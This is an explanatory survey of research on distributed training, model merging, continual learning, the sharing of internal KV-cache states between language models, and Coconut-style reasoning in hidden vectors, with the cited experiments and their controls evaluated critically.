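Averaging gradients at every step requires each copy to send roughly as many numbers as it has weights, thousands of times over. That is why developers normally train a large model in one data centre, as Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, explains. A method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets the copies work alone for a while. Each copy takes H training steps on its own data and then reports how far its weights have moved:

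Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_start − θₘ).

Here θ_start is the weights all the copies started with, and θₘ is the weights copy m ended with. Subtracting Δ from θ_start would give the average of the copies' weights. DiLoCo gets much better results by treating Δ as a gradient and adding momentum, so each update also carries forward part of the previous ones. The copies communicate once every H steps, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. But they no longer exactly match a single learner, because after the first step each copy computes its gradients at slightly different weights.

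The approximation still works well over short intervals. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) split each model's weights into 24 groups and synchronised one group at every step, so each weight went 24 steps between synchronisations. A central program combined the updates while the learners carried on working. Eight separate learners trained a model with five billion weights on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8 per cent on seven text tests, against 70.1 per cent for ordinary training, and the two methods performed about equally well on models of up to nine billion weights.

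They also simulated hardware failures in a system of 1.2 million chips where each chip failed about once a year, so that some chip failed every 26 seconds. The eight learners still spent 88 per cent of the available time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also reports a run in which copies of a model with 12 billion weights were spread across four regions of the United States and connected by links of only two to five gigabits a second.

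These systems depend on regular correction. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that each synchronisation resets the disagreement between copies to zero, and that ignoring failed synchronisations can make training unstable. Reddy simulated copies drifting apart, using four sites and a tiny network of 22,000 weights. To send less data, the sites and a central hub exchanged updates rounded to four bits per number. The sites applied the rounded updates while the hub kept the unrounded versions, so the sites' weights gradually drifted away from the hub's. The loss was 1.8 per cent higher than with perfect links after 40 rounds, and 86 per cent higher after 640. The penalty disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded updates as the sites.

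### How averaging can erase what two models know

Even two models that compute exactly the same thing can have weights that are useless to average. Many neural networks use the function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Model A has two hidden units and computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which always equals x. For x = 3 it gives 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 − 3 = −3. Model B is the same network with its two hidden units swapped.

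| | Unit 1, weight in | Unit 1, weight out | Unit 2, weight in | Unit 2, weight out | Output for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Model B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged network outputs 0 for every input. The two models agree on every answer, but they store the knowledge in different places, and averaging pairs weights only by their position.

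The mismatch is easy to fix here by swapping model B's units back before averaging, but a real layer has many more possible arrangements. Even ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the layer computes. Researchers have developed methods that search for a matching order before merging two networks.

Copies that start from the same trained weights mostly avoid this problem, because their units begin in the same places. Most model merging therefore combines specialists trained from a common base model. The usual method subtracts the base model's weights from each specialist's, averages these changes and adds some fraction of the average back to the base. This can still fail if the specialists changed the same weights in incompatible ways.

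### Merges that collapse

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested 22 merges of two to eight specialist models from four model families. Seven were destructive, meaning the merged model scored on average more than ten points below the base model or became extremely bad at predicting ordinary text. The other fifteen were harmless. They scored at most one point below the base model, and some scored higher.

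One destructive merge combined a mathematics specialist with a programming specialist, both built on Qwen2.5-7B. On a set of school mathematics problems, the two specialists scored 84 and 82 per cent, but the merged model scored 22 per cent. Its average score over six tests was 49.5, against 68.0 for the base model. This merge added half of the specialists' averaged weight changes to the base model, and adding all of them lowered the average score to 28.8.

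Lee and colleagues tried to predict these failures from the weights alone. For each weight, the average squared change across the specialists equals the square of their average change plus the variance between them. If one specialist raises a weight by 0.02 and the other lowers it by 0.02, the adjustments cancel in the average, and the squared change is all variance. The researchers call this variance interference, I, and score each planned merge of K specialists as c√(I/K), where c is the fraction of the average change added to the base. Scores above a fixed threshold flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. Twelve of the fourteen predictions the researchers made before testing were correct.

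The score missed two failed merges because it measures disagreement and cannot detect damage from a large change that both specialists share. One of these merges combined a programming model with an instruction-following version of the same model, and its average fell from 68.1 to 39.3.

The most important result for a population of working copies may be that learning more can make a merge worse. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the copies could still merge safely. They then trained both copies for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each copy got better at predicting text in its own field, but the merged model scored 20.3 points below the base model.

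They also devised a repair that keeps only the averaged changes that are largest relative to the interference in each layer. The repaired mathematics and programming model averaged 67.8, almost as high as the base model. But the repair shrank the update to 2.2 per cent of the size of the plain average, and simply scaling the plain average down by the same amount also avoided the collapse. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the repaired model scored 30 per cent, compared with 54 for the mathematics specialist. A merge can therefore avoid damaging a model without passing on much of what the specialists learned.

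Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, estimated how much merging increases a specialist's loss on its own task. Near a point where the specialist has learned the task well, the increase is approximately ½dᵀHd, where d is the displacement between the specialist's weights and the merged model's, and H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A small move in a sharply curved direction can therefore ruin the model, even though a large move in a flat direction adds little loss. In a small experiment with transformers, however, this measure tracked the damage no better than the plain distance between the specialists and the base. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the total size of the specialists' changes separated destructive from harmless merges very well, whereas measures of how often they changed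 weights in opposite directions did not. So far, the distance the copies have moved seems to be the best warning sign of a damaging merge.

### Several writers, one model

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, measured more directly how much knowledge survives a merge. They gave several copies of Qwen3-1.7B, which they call writers, different sets of facts to learn, then combined the copies' weight changes in one model. Each change had to be small enough that the weights would still round to their published values. That restriction probably affects the exact figures, but the writers could still learn well under it. In the table, "before" is the average share of its own facts that each writer recalled, and "after" is the share of all the facts that the combined model recalled.

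| Facts | Writers | How the researchers combined them | Before | After | Worst-off writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, similar wording | 2 | One average | 56% | 26% | 25% |
| Invented, similar wording | 2 | Larger change kept for each weight | 56% | 33% | 33% |
| Invented, similar wording | 4 | Larger change kept for each weight | 57% | 18% | 17% |
| Real, different subjects | 2 | One average | 94% | 21% | 20% |
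| Real, different subjects | 2 | Sum, after training to limit side effects | 93% | 87% | 83% |
| Real, different subjects | 4 | Sum, after training to limit side effects | 94% | 51% | 3% |
| Real, different subjects | 8 | Sum, after training to limit side effects | 94% | 2% | 0% |
| Real, different subjects | 4 | Average after each of six rounds | 85% | 78% | 70% |

The 33 per cent figure is the best result that any merging rule applied after training achieved for two writers with invented facts. These facts all used the same sentence pattern with different names, which makes this an especially hard case. A single writer that studied all of them recalled 56 per cent, so the model could hold more of the facts than the merge preserved.

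Liu and colleagues also tested whether the losses came from two writers changing the same weight. They assigned each writer different layers of the model. The writers recalled 35 and 39 per cent of their own facts before the merge, but only 23 and 15 per cent afterwards. The changes interfered because every layer affects the answer. Each writer's changes altered the model's responses to both writers' questions by about the same amount.

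This explains why it helped to train each writer to learn its own facts without changing the model's predictions on unrelated text. With one writer on medicine and another on everything else, the combined model kept 87 per cent of the facts. With four writers, it kept only 24 and 3 per cent of the facts from the two writers with the fewest sentences to learn, and 56 per cent from each of the others. A population that pooled knowledge this way could lose what copies had learned in its smaller specialities.

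Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition in *Learning Not to Interfere* (2026). One model identified house numbers in photographs with 97.6 per cent accuracy. When they added the changes from seven models trained on other tasks, its accuracy fell to 41.0 per cent. They then retrained the other seven to keep their own skills but respond like the original base model to images from other tasks. With the changes from these retrained models added instead, the house-number model's accuracy was 94.9 per cent. This method requires sample images from the other tasks, so someone must know roughly what the other copies will be doing.

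Merging more often also helps. In the last row of the table, four writers started each of six rounds from the same combined model, studied their own facts and averaged their changes. If a merge damaged a writer's facts, the writer could repair them in the next round. The researchers used no more training in total than for a single merge, and the model kept 78 per cent of the facts. With eight writers it kept only 27 per cent, and at least one writer lost all its facts. As in DiLoCo, which works at a larger scale, copies can pool what they learn if they merge before their weights have drifted far apart.

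None of these experiments tested whether a merge also passes on goals, which Sotala and Valpola left as an open question. Lee and colleagues warn that merging can combine models' weaknesses as well as their abilities. They also warn that their score does not measure safety.

### Models from different families

Bostrom expected minds of different designs to have trouble sharing memories, and models of different designs do have trouble pooling what they learn through their weights. Models from different families may have different numbers of layers and hidden states of different lengths, so there may be no matching weights to average. Even parts that do the same job in two models may represent information differently.

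Developers can get around this by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Hinton calls this kind of teaching slow, although computers do it much faster than people. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a more direct method using adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task. A separate network learned to match parts of Qwen and Llama adapters that do similar jobs, and to turn the contents of the Qwen adapters into corrections for the Llama adapters.

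On six tests of extracting information from text, the corrected Llama models averaged 71.4 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness. That was better than a distillation method (63.2) and averaging adapters from Llama models alone (67.6), but worse than Llama models trained directly on each task (78.4). The translating network also needed examples from the tasks to train on, so the method still falls well short of copying a skill as a file.

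### Patel's firms of copied workers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) with help from the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The essay describes what a company might become if these methods worked well. Patel assumes AI workers that can do almost anything a person can, and thinks people underestimate what such workers could do together because they focus on how clever each one would be.

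A firm could copy its best engineer a million times, along with skills and judgment that the engineer could never fully explain. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together. The firm could spread training costs over so many copies that it would make sense to give each one years of specialised expertise. Copies of the chief executive could replace the middle managers, review every piece of code and answer every customer.

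Patel's central example is "mega-Sundar", an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A human executive knows the company through reports and meetings, whereas mega-Sundar would send out smaller, specialised versions of itself and then absorb everything they learned. It might do this through written summaries, internal states or precise edits to particular weights, and not necessarily by averaging weights. Google might find it worthwhile to spend $100 billion a year running this one mind, because a single good decision could be worth billions.

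Such firms could also evolve, because each could start a new company from an exact copy of itself, and competition would favour the versions that did best. Even a successful human company cannot reproduce itself this way, since its culture and know-how depend on particular people. Patel still expects markets to matter, because a very large firm could lose touch with reality without profits and losses to correct it. He also expects shareholders to find it harder to supervise workers who know vastly more than they do.

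He was only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work. The 2026 experiments bear most directly on his claim that the firm would preserve and consider every bit of knowledge from millions of copies. In the merging experiments, even eight writers could lose nearly everything, and the smallest contributors tended to lose most. Better methods may reduce these losses. Written summaries would avoid them, but the copies would then be exchanging words again.

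### Learning on the job

Some of what Patel describes already exists. Any company that serves a model to many users runs many copies of the same weights, and developers routinely distil large models into smaller ones. Lee and colleagues report that developers also merge specialist models when they build commercial ones. But the distilling and merging happen before the model is deployed. Mega-Sundar would need copies that keep learning after deployment, and it would have to absorb what they learn without losing its existing knowledge.

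O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested a simple version of this with a single model, without merging copies. They trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked it new questions about the first nineteen. The model answered 1 per cent correctly when each lesson had only repeated a fact in two fixed forms, and 46 per cent when each lesson had used 24 varied examples, including questions and consequences.

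How well the model remembered an older fact depended mainly on how it learned the later ones. Using varied examples for ten later facts raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. When the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact typically kept about 69 per cent of the boost in probability that training had given it, so the model had not entirely erased the fact.

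Rehearsal, which mixes earlier material into each new batch, can reduce forgetting. Liu and colleagues taught a model six batches of facts in sequence, and it kept 19 per cent of what it had learned from the first. With rehearsal, it kept 85 per cent. But rehearsal requires storing the old material and training on it again. In a similar sequence, a model with eight billion weights retained earlier facts well, but the share of new facts it learned fell from 76 per cent in the first batch to 38 per cent in the sixth.

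Giving a model the relevant fact in its prompt is much simpler. O'Neill and colleagues' original model answered 91 per cent of questions correctly this way without extra training, though they marked these answers more leniently than those in the test of twenty facts. The model can use the fact only while it remains in the prompt, but adding it cannot damage anything else the model knows.

Operators also have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. Liu and colleagues point out that safety reviews, test results and outside approvals apply to one exact version of a model, and that changing the weights means repeating much of that work. If every copy changed every day, there would be no single version to test. They note that Apple keeps one base model fixed and adds interchangeable adapters for different jobs.

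In 2026, deployed language models generally keep the same weights until their developer releases an update. If one copy learns how to fix a fault in a company's software, it can leave a note for the others, as teams of AI agents do. The developer may also collect records of such work, where users and the law allow it, and train the next version on them. Every copy of that version then has whatever the training retained. This pools the copies' experience, but through a central training run and with a delay that depends on the release schedule, whereas Bostrom imagined copies synchronising every hour.

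## Models that pass each other internal states instead of text

When one copy of a model leaves a note for the others, it has to put what it knows into words. Models can avoid this by sharing internal states, which doesn't change any model's weights. One model sends part of its KV cache to another, the receiver, which uses it while working out an answer. Since 2025 several research groups have built such systems, and most report better answers than with text messages, in much less time. In 2026 two groups gave the receivers the wrong messages, and some of the systems did just as well on ordinary test questions.

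### Cache-to-Cache

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) first tested whether the cache for a piece of text can hold useful information from outside that text. They showed a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted all the cache entries except those for the question. The model answered 62.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 58.4 per cent when it had never seen the examples, so the question's entries held some useful information from the examples.

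If those entries can carry help from earlier text, they might also carry help from another model. The system works in five steps:

1. The sharer and the receiver read the same question, and each builds its own KV cache.
2. The software matches the two caches. It pairs each of the receiver's tokens with the sharer's token that covers most of the same text, and pairs the models' layers starting from the last.
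3. For each pair of layers, a trained adapter takes in both caches and calculates a correction in the receiver's format.
4. The software adds the correction to the receiver's cache, but only in layers where a learned switch is on.
5. The receiver writes its answer using the corrected cache.

For each layer, the result is

new cache = C_R + F(C_R, C_S),

where C_R is the receiver's cache, C_S is the sharer's and F is the adapter. Training changes only the adapter. Fu and colleagues trained it on half a million general examples, adjusting it to make the receiver more likely to produce the reference responses.

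The receiver had to keep its own cache for the method to work. When a translated version of the sharer's cache replaced it, accuracy on four multiple-choice tests averaged 20.7 per cent, no better than guessing, compared with 48.0 per cent for the full system.

With three different sharers, average accuracy was 6.4 to 14.2 percentage points higher than that of single models. It was also about 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than when the sharer wrote the receiver a text message, and the system was on average 2.5 times faster than with text, mostly because the sharer did not have to write. In one pair of small models, the sharer took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message, while the adapter merged the caches in 0.09 seconds.

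Fu and colleagues also looked for the source of the improvement. The receiver averaged 37.0 per cent alone, 48.0 per cent with a different model as sharer, and 46.4 per cent with a copy of itself as sharer. They attributed the 1.6-point difference between the two sharers to the different model's distinct understanding of the question. But most of the gain appeared even with the copy, whose cache for the same question adds no information.

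### Messages from unrelated questions

Comparing a receiver that gets messages with one that gets none measures the effect of the whole system, including the adapter. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, separated the two by leaving the adapter in place and swapping the messages, so that each question came with the sharer's cache for a different question. They defined two quantities:

system gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with no message

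pairing gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with a wrong message

The wrong message works like a placebo in a drug trial. If patients who take the placebo recover as often as those who take the drug, the drug's ingredients did not cause the recovery. The table shows results for an adapter that Fu and colleagues released, with Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver.

| Test | No message | Right message | Wrong message | System gain | Pairing gain |
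|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 30.63% | 42.92% | 43.39% | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 39.20% | 52.60% | 52.60% | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 39.08% | 54.52% | 54.10% | 15.44 | 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues tested LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one model share caches, the same way. Across five combinations of system and test, the pairing gain never exceeded 0.60 points, although the system gain reached 15.44 points.

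An adapter can improve the receiver's answers even when the sharer passes it nothing useful. In the formula for the new cache, the correction F(C_R, C_S) depends on both the receiver's cache and the sharer's, and training rewards any correction that leads to better answers. The adapter can therefore learn to improve the receiver's own states and largely ignore the sharer's, much as ordinary training would improve the receiver. The adapter in Fu and colleagues' comparison was large enough to do this, with 478 million weights, not many fewer than the receiver itself.

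Wu and colleagues checked this explanation by averaging the adapter's output over five unrelated messages, which removes most of what is specific to any one of them. The receiver kept 93 to 96 per cent of the accuracy it had with the right message. They also tried stronger sharers with another receiver. The strongest sharer scored 29.85 points higher on MMLU-Redux than the weakest, but the receiver scored only 3.54 points higher with the strongest sharer than with the weakest.

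Some of their results for Cache-to-Cache are harder to interpret. They trained new adapters for six other pairs of models, and in 29 of 35 combinations of pair and test, the receiver did worse with Cache-to-Cache than alone. Fu and colleagues had reported a five-point gain for one of those pairs, so the new adapters may have been worse than the originals. This problem doesn't affect the results in the table, which come from the released adapter.

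### Sending the states of a draft answer

In Cache-to-Cache, the sharer reads the question but writes no answer, so the cache it sends cannot reflect one. In Wu and colleagues' own system, Draft-KV, the sharer first writes a draft, usually a brief explanation followed by its chosen answer. The software then sends the keys and values for the draft's tokens, which the sharer computed from the question and its attempt at an answer.

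At a few chosen layers, one matrix converts the keys to the receiver's format and another converts the values. The receiver reads the converted keys and values through an extra attention step and keeps them separate from its own cache. The interface has 1.05 million trainable weights, 348 times fewer than the Cache-to-Cache adapter that Wu and colleagues compared it with.

They trained the interface in three stages. In the first, the receiver had to reproduce a passage of text, including a random key, from the sharer's states alone. Only this message contained the key, so the receiver had to read it to succeed. In the second, the receiver learned to answer questions from the sharer's drafts, some of which were wrong. The third stage used science questions and added a penalty whenever a message from another question made the correct answer much less likely than it would be with no message.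 The penalty stops the receiver from learning to rely on every message. It also makes the pairing gain easier to interpret, because a receiver badly misled by wrong messages would show a large pairing gain even if the right messages did not help.

The clearest result comes from using Qwen3-8B as the sharer and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion weights, as the receiver. On MMLU-Redux the receiver scored 78.04 per cent with the right message, 36.40 per cent with a wrong one and 37.45 per cent with none. The pairing gain (the score with the right message minus the score with a wrong one) was therefore 41.64 points, and only about one point of it came from wrong messages lowering the score. With the right message, the receiver scored slightly higher than the sharer did alone (75.04 per cent). Stronger sharers now also helped much more than weaker ones. With a sharer of 0.6 billion weights,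 the same receiver scored only 46.11 per cent.

The gain from pairing the models depended on sending the entries for the draft. When Wu and colleagues kept the same design, with a sharer of 1.7 billion weights, but sent the entries for the question instead, the gain on ARC-Challenge fell from 45.90 points to 0.17.

They also gave the receiver each draft as ordinary text. Draft-KV did better than text in 33 of 35 combinations of models and tests, and its average lead across all 35 was 5.85 points. They conclude that the internal states keep information that is lost in the text. That may be right, but training could also explain the result. The interface had been trained to use drafts, partly on questions from the same collections as two of the five tests, while the receiver that read the text had no such training. The wrong-message test can't separate these explanations, because it shows only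 that the receiver needs the right message, and drafts sent as text would pass it too.

Text also delivered most of the benefit. When the small receiver got Qwen3-8B's drafts as text, it scored 72.05 per cent on MMLU-Redux, so the internal states added six points to a gain of nearly 35. Draft-KV also loses the main source of Cache-to-Cache's speed, because the sharer has to write a draft one token at a time.

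In a harder test, Wu and colleagues took questions that require combining facts from several passages and divided the passages at random between the sharer and the receiver. Draft-KV beat text in all 14 combinations of models and tests, by 6.41 points on average. With Qwen3-8B as the sharer, the small receiver answered 42.48 per cent of the questions in the HotpotQA collection exactly right. Alone, the receiver scored 32.28 per cent and the sharer 35.21 per cent, so together they answered questions that neither could answer from its own half.

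However, in six of the 14 combinations, most of them with weaker sharers, the receiver did worse with the message than without it. Wrong messages were also more harmful here. They lowered accuracy by 11 points on average compared with no message, probably because the receiver treated evidence about another question as evidence about its own.

### Copies of one model

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, which needs no adapter because every agent runs the same model. In one version, four copies act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. Each copy reasons for up to 80 steps in hidden states instead of words, then passes on its whole cache, from every layer. The software places this cache before the next copy's own, so that the next copy continues as if it had already read and thought everything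 in it.

Over nine tests, teams of model copies that passed each other caches of internal states outperformed a single model by an average of 14.6 per cent. They outperformed the same teams communicating in text by an average of 2.8 per cent and were about four times faster. Zou and colleagues proved that receiving a cache is equivalent to receiving the previous copy's outputs directly. However, their main experiments did not include a control in which models received the wrong message. When Wu and colleagues added one on ARC-Challenge, only 0.60 points of the system's 4.86-point gain depended on receiving the right message.

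A small pairing gain can mean that the message carries no information, or that it carries information the receiver does not need. For example, a model that can already solve a school mathematics problem may not benefit from another model's work on it. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, distinguished these cases by giving the sharer facts that the receiver could not work out. The sharer read four invented pairings of nonsense words, such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel". The receiver saw only one of the words and had to choose its partner from four options. Cheng and colleagues then compared the receiver's results with the right cache and with a cache from another example, both on this task and on ordinary tests. The receiver in each row is Qwen3-8B.

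| System | Task | Right cache | Wrong cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | Private word pairs | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm | Private word pairs | 32% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache | Private word pairs | 23% | 23% |
| LatentMAS | School mathematics | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| LatentMAS | School science | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| LatentMAS | Medical exam questions | 75.2% | 74.8% |

Copies in LatentMAS could therefore read each other's caches perfectly, but they gained almost nothing from doing so on ordinary questions. When the receiver was given another example's cache, with the wrong word pairs, it usually chose the option that cache indicated, and its accuracy fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This shows that the receiver was using what the cache contained.

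The medical questions show why a test for communication should use a wrong message rather than an empty one. The receiver needed a normal cache in front of its own, but it hardly mattered which question that cache was about. Substituting a cache from an unrelated question lowered its score by only 0.4 points. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered it by 14.7 points, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of communication.

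KVComm passes on internal states from only some of a model's layers, 11 out of 36 in this test, and most of the private information was lost. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer through Cache-to-Cache. Its designers had trained it on text that both models read, so it was not designed for this test, and Cheng and colleagues tried only one released adapter. Still, this result and the near-zero pairing gains give little reason to think that Cache-to-Cache's improvements came from information in the sharer model.

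When Cheng and colleagues gave the receiver the word pairs as text in its prompt, it also scored 100 per cent. Between copies of a model, the cache conveyed these facts as well as text did, but no better. LatentMAS's measured advantage is mainly speed, as one would expect between exact copies.

### Translating between different models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, that the value of a message depends on what the receiver already has. They passed the cache of one copy of Qwen3-4B to another, deleting parts of it on the way. When the receiver was also given the question, it answered 88 per cent of school mathematics problems correctly with only 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values, and 92 per cent with all 288. When it was not given the question, its accuracy was still low with 150 groups.

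They concluded that an adapter between different models should preserve nearly the whole cache, and called this approach dense latent communication. They first trained their adapter to turn the sharer's cache for a text into the cache the receiver would have computed from the same text. They then trained it to help the receiver answer questions, sometimes with the question hidden from the receiver.

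The experiments covered all six pairings of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, counting each direction separately. Receivers that had only the translated cache, and never saw the question, answered 82 to 91 per cent of the school mathematics problems correctly. Guessing numerical answers would not succeed that often, so the cache must have carried the problem itself. This is convincing evidence of communication, although the main experiments did not include a control in which the receiver got the wrong message. Receivers given the sharer's text messages instead answered only 19 to 57 per cent correctly, but a written message can leave out details of the question, and in practice someone could just forward the question itself.

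In another experiment, two agents each read a document before seeing any question. A third agent, a model with four billion weights, then received a question that required both documents. It gave exactly the right answer 56 per cent of the time when it used the translated caches of the first two agents, and 36 per cent of the time when it read all the documents itself. The caches could not have given it more facts about the case, because the documents contained all the evidence. The larger model that had read the documents may have organised the facts more usefully, or the adapter may have benefited from training on this type of question, which the receiver lacked when it read the documents itself.

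Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, divided evidence between small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, which have different vocabularies and numbers of layers. Their adapter, XKV, compresses both models' caches into a small shared memory, from which each position in the receiver's cache retrieves relevant information. XKV averaged 52.4 per cent over nine pairings, against 48.9 for text. It did better than text on four of five question sets and was 6.8 times faster.

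The main comparison doesn't test the receiver with the wrong message or on its own. Both controls matter because the receiver's scores barely changed with the sharer. On HotpotQA, with three sharers of different sizes from different families, the Llama receiver scored 55.0, 55.1 and 55.7, and the Qwen receiver scored between 40.7 and 41.0. With text messages, the scores varied by seven or eight points depending on the sharer. Every sharer had the same evidence, so a good channel might well smooth out the differences between them. But the same pattern would appear if the adapter mostly improved the receiver without using the message. Swapping the messages would show which explanation is right.

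Khare avoided adapters altogether. He used pairs of Qwen3 models whose caches have the same dimensions and simply blended the two caches for a question:

blended cache = θ × sharer's cache + (1 − θ) × receiver's cache.

The receiver uses only its own cache at θ = 0 and only the sharer's at θ = 1. With Qwen3-8B as sharer and Qwen3-4B as receiver, an even blend of the two caches raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 78.0 to 86.6 per cent, above the larger model's own 85.0. This 8.6-point gain is the largest in the study, but it depends on choosing θ after seeing the test results. Choosing θ on a separate set of questions would have given 84.4 per cent, a gain of 6.4 points and slightly better than a text hint from the sharer. When the smaller model of a pair was the sharer, the gain was never more than about one point.

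Khare did not test wrong messages either, but there is less reason to suspect that the gain comes from something other than the message, because the method has no trained adapter that could produce it. Blending in the cache from a different question would show whether the receiver benefits from the larger model's processing of this question or just from a slight change to its own states.

Wrong-message controls are becoming more thorough. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) applies them to models that refine a whole text over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. On one set of science questions, each wrong message comes from a question with a different answer, so it cannot point to the right option by chance. Another control sends an agent's own message back to it through the same adapter. If that helps as much as a message from another agent,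 the benefit does not depend on having a second agent.

### How far models share a format

The evidence largely supports Bostrom's view that minds need a common format to share memories directly. In tests of phi-4 and three sizes of Qwen3, copies of the same model used each other's caches almost perfectly without training. But a shared format is not always enough. Copies of Mistral-Nemo-12B answered only about 85 per cent of Cheng and colleagues' private questions through the cache, compared with nearly 100 per cent from text, and copies of Llama-3.2-3B could not use the LatentMAS messages at all.

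Copies that have since learned different things fall in between. Khare describes a system called DroidSpeak, which shares caches among models fine-tuned from one base model but recomputes some layers in the receiving model to recover lost quality. Copies that have specialised might therefore be able to use only part of one another's internal states, just as their weights become harder to merge the more they diverge.

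Separately trained models usually need a learned translation to use each other's caches. When Khare gave the receiving model only the sharing model's cache, both pairings of his two smallest models scored close to chance. The exception was Qwen3-4B, which answered 83 per cent of ARC-Challenge questions correctly from Qwen3-8B's raw cache, while Qwen3-8B scored 39 per cent using Qwen3-4B's. The two models belong to the same family, so this does not show that unrelated models develop a common format on their own. The translation can still be simple. Draft-KV needs only two matrices for each layer it connects, which suggests that different models represent much of the same information in forms that are fairly easy to convert.

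The practical difficulty is the number of adapters needed. Each adapter works in one direction between two particular models, so ten different models would need 90 adapters to communicate freely, and a new version of any one model could require 18 new ones. If all ten could translate into and out of a common internal format, like the one Sotala and Valpola proposed for brains, 20 adapters would be enough. For now, text is the only common format that nearly all language models can use.

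## Reasoning in vectors instead of words: the Coconut experiments

A model can also pass an internal state to itself. Normally it has to choose a token before continuing, but Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed that requirement in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), lets a model work through a problem in hidden states and write only the answer. They suggested that one hidden state could hold several possible next steps, letting the model follow many paths at once. Researchers later found this ability in small models trained only for such tasks, but not in models that had first learned to predict ordinary text.

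### How Coconut works

An ordinary model's next input is the list of numbers that represents the token it just chose. Coconut instead uses the model's last hidden state, which is a list of the same length. One marker switches the model into this mode and another switches it back to writing text.

A pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as input, so Hao and colleagues introduced them in stages. They started with questions that had written solutions. For a three-step solution, the first stage replaced step one with a hidden state, and the model still had to write steps two and three and the answer. The next stage also replaced step two, and the last replaced step three, leaving only the answer in words. At each stage, they scored the model only on the remaining text, so the hidden states did not have to reproduce the deleted sentences and could take any form that helped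 the model write what came next.

The method failed without the stages. A model trained on the final format from the start solved 14.4 per cent of school mathematics problems, slightly fewer than the 16.5 per cent solved by a model that answered without any reasoning. Training is also slow because each hidden state depends on the one before it, so the computer has to calculate them one at a time, whereas it can process written text all at once.

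### A search worked by hand

Hao and colleagues tested planning with ProsQA, a set of logic questions they wrote in which the model has to find a path through invented categories. A small question of this kind might be: "Tom is a borp. Tom is a fenk. Every borp is a mip. Every fenk is a tarn. Every tarn is a yonk. Every sark is a zell. Is Tom a yonk or a zell?"

A model that reasons in writing has to begin with either "Tom is a borp" or "Tom is a fenk". Both are true, and neither mentions a yonk or a zell. If it picks the first, it continues with "Every borp is a mip" and gets stuck, because there are no further facts about mips. It then has to go back and start from the other fact. In one of Hao and colleagues' examples, a model in this position invented a fact.

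Breadth-first search avoids the choice by following every path one step at a time. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, showed how a single vector could do this. Each name has its own list of numbers, u, and a vector that holds k names is

t = (1/√k) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k).

Dividing by √k keeps the vector the same length however many names it holds. At each step, attention compares the vector with every fact in the question. If the vector contains the first name in a fact, the model adds the second name to the vector. It then removes small stray values and gives all the remaining names equal weight.

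| Step | Names in the vector | Weight of each name |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Tom | 1.00 |
| 1 | Tom, borp, fenk | 0.58 |
| 2 | Tom, borp, fenk, mip, tarn | 0.45 |
| 3 | Tom, borp, fenk, mip, tarn, yonk | 0.41 |

To answer, the model checks how strongly the last vector matches each option. The match is 0.41 for yonk and 0 for zell, so the model answers that Tom is a yonk. The dead end at mip did not slow the model down, because it was following the other path at the same time.

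### The theorem on graph search

Questions like this are examples of graph reachability, the problem of deciding whether a chain of links leads from one point to another. Zhu and colleagues proved that a transformer (the standard design for language models) with only two layers can solve it in D vector steps, where D is the largest number of links separating any point from another it can reach. The best known method for transformers that have a fixed number of layers and write out their steps takes on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of points. For 50 categories, none more than four links apart, that is four vector steps compared with on the order of 2,500 written ones.

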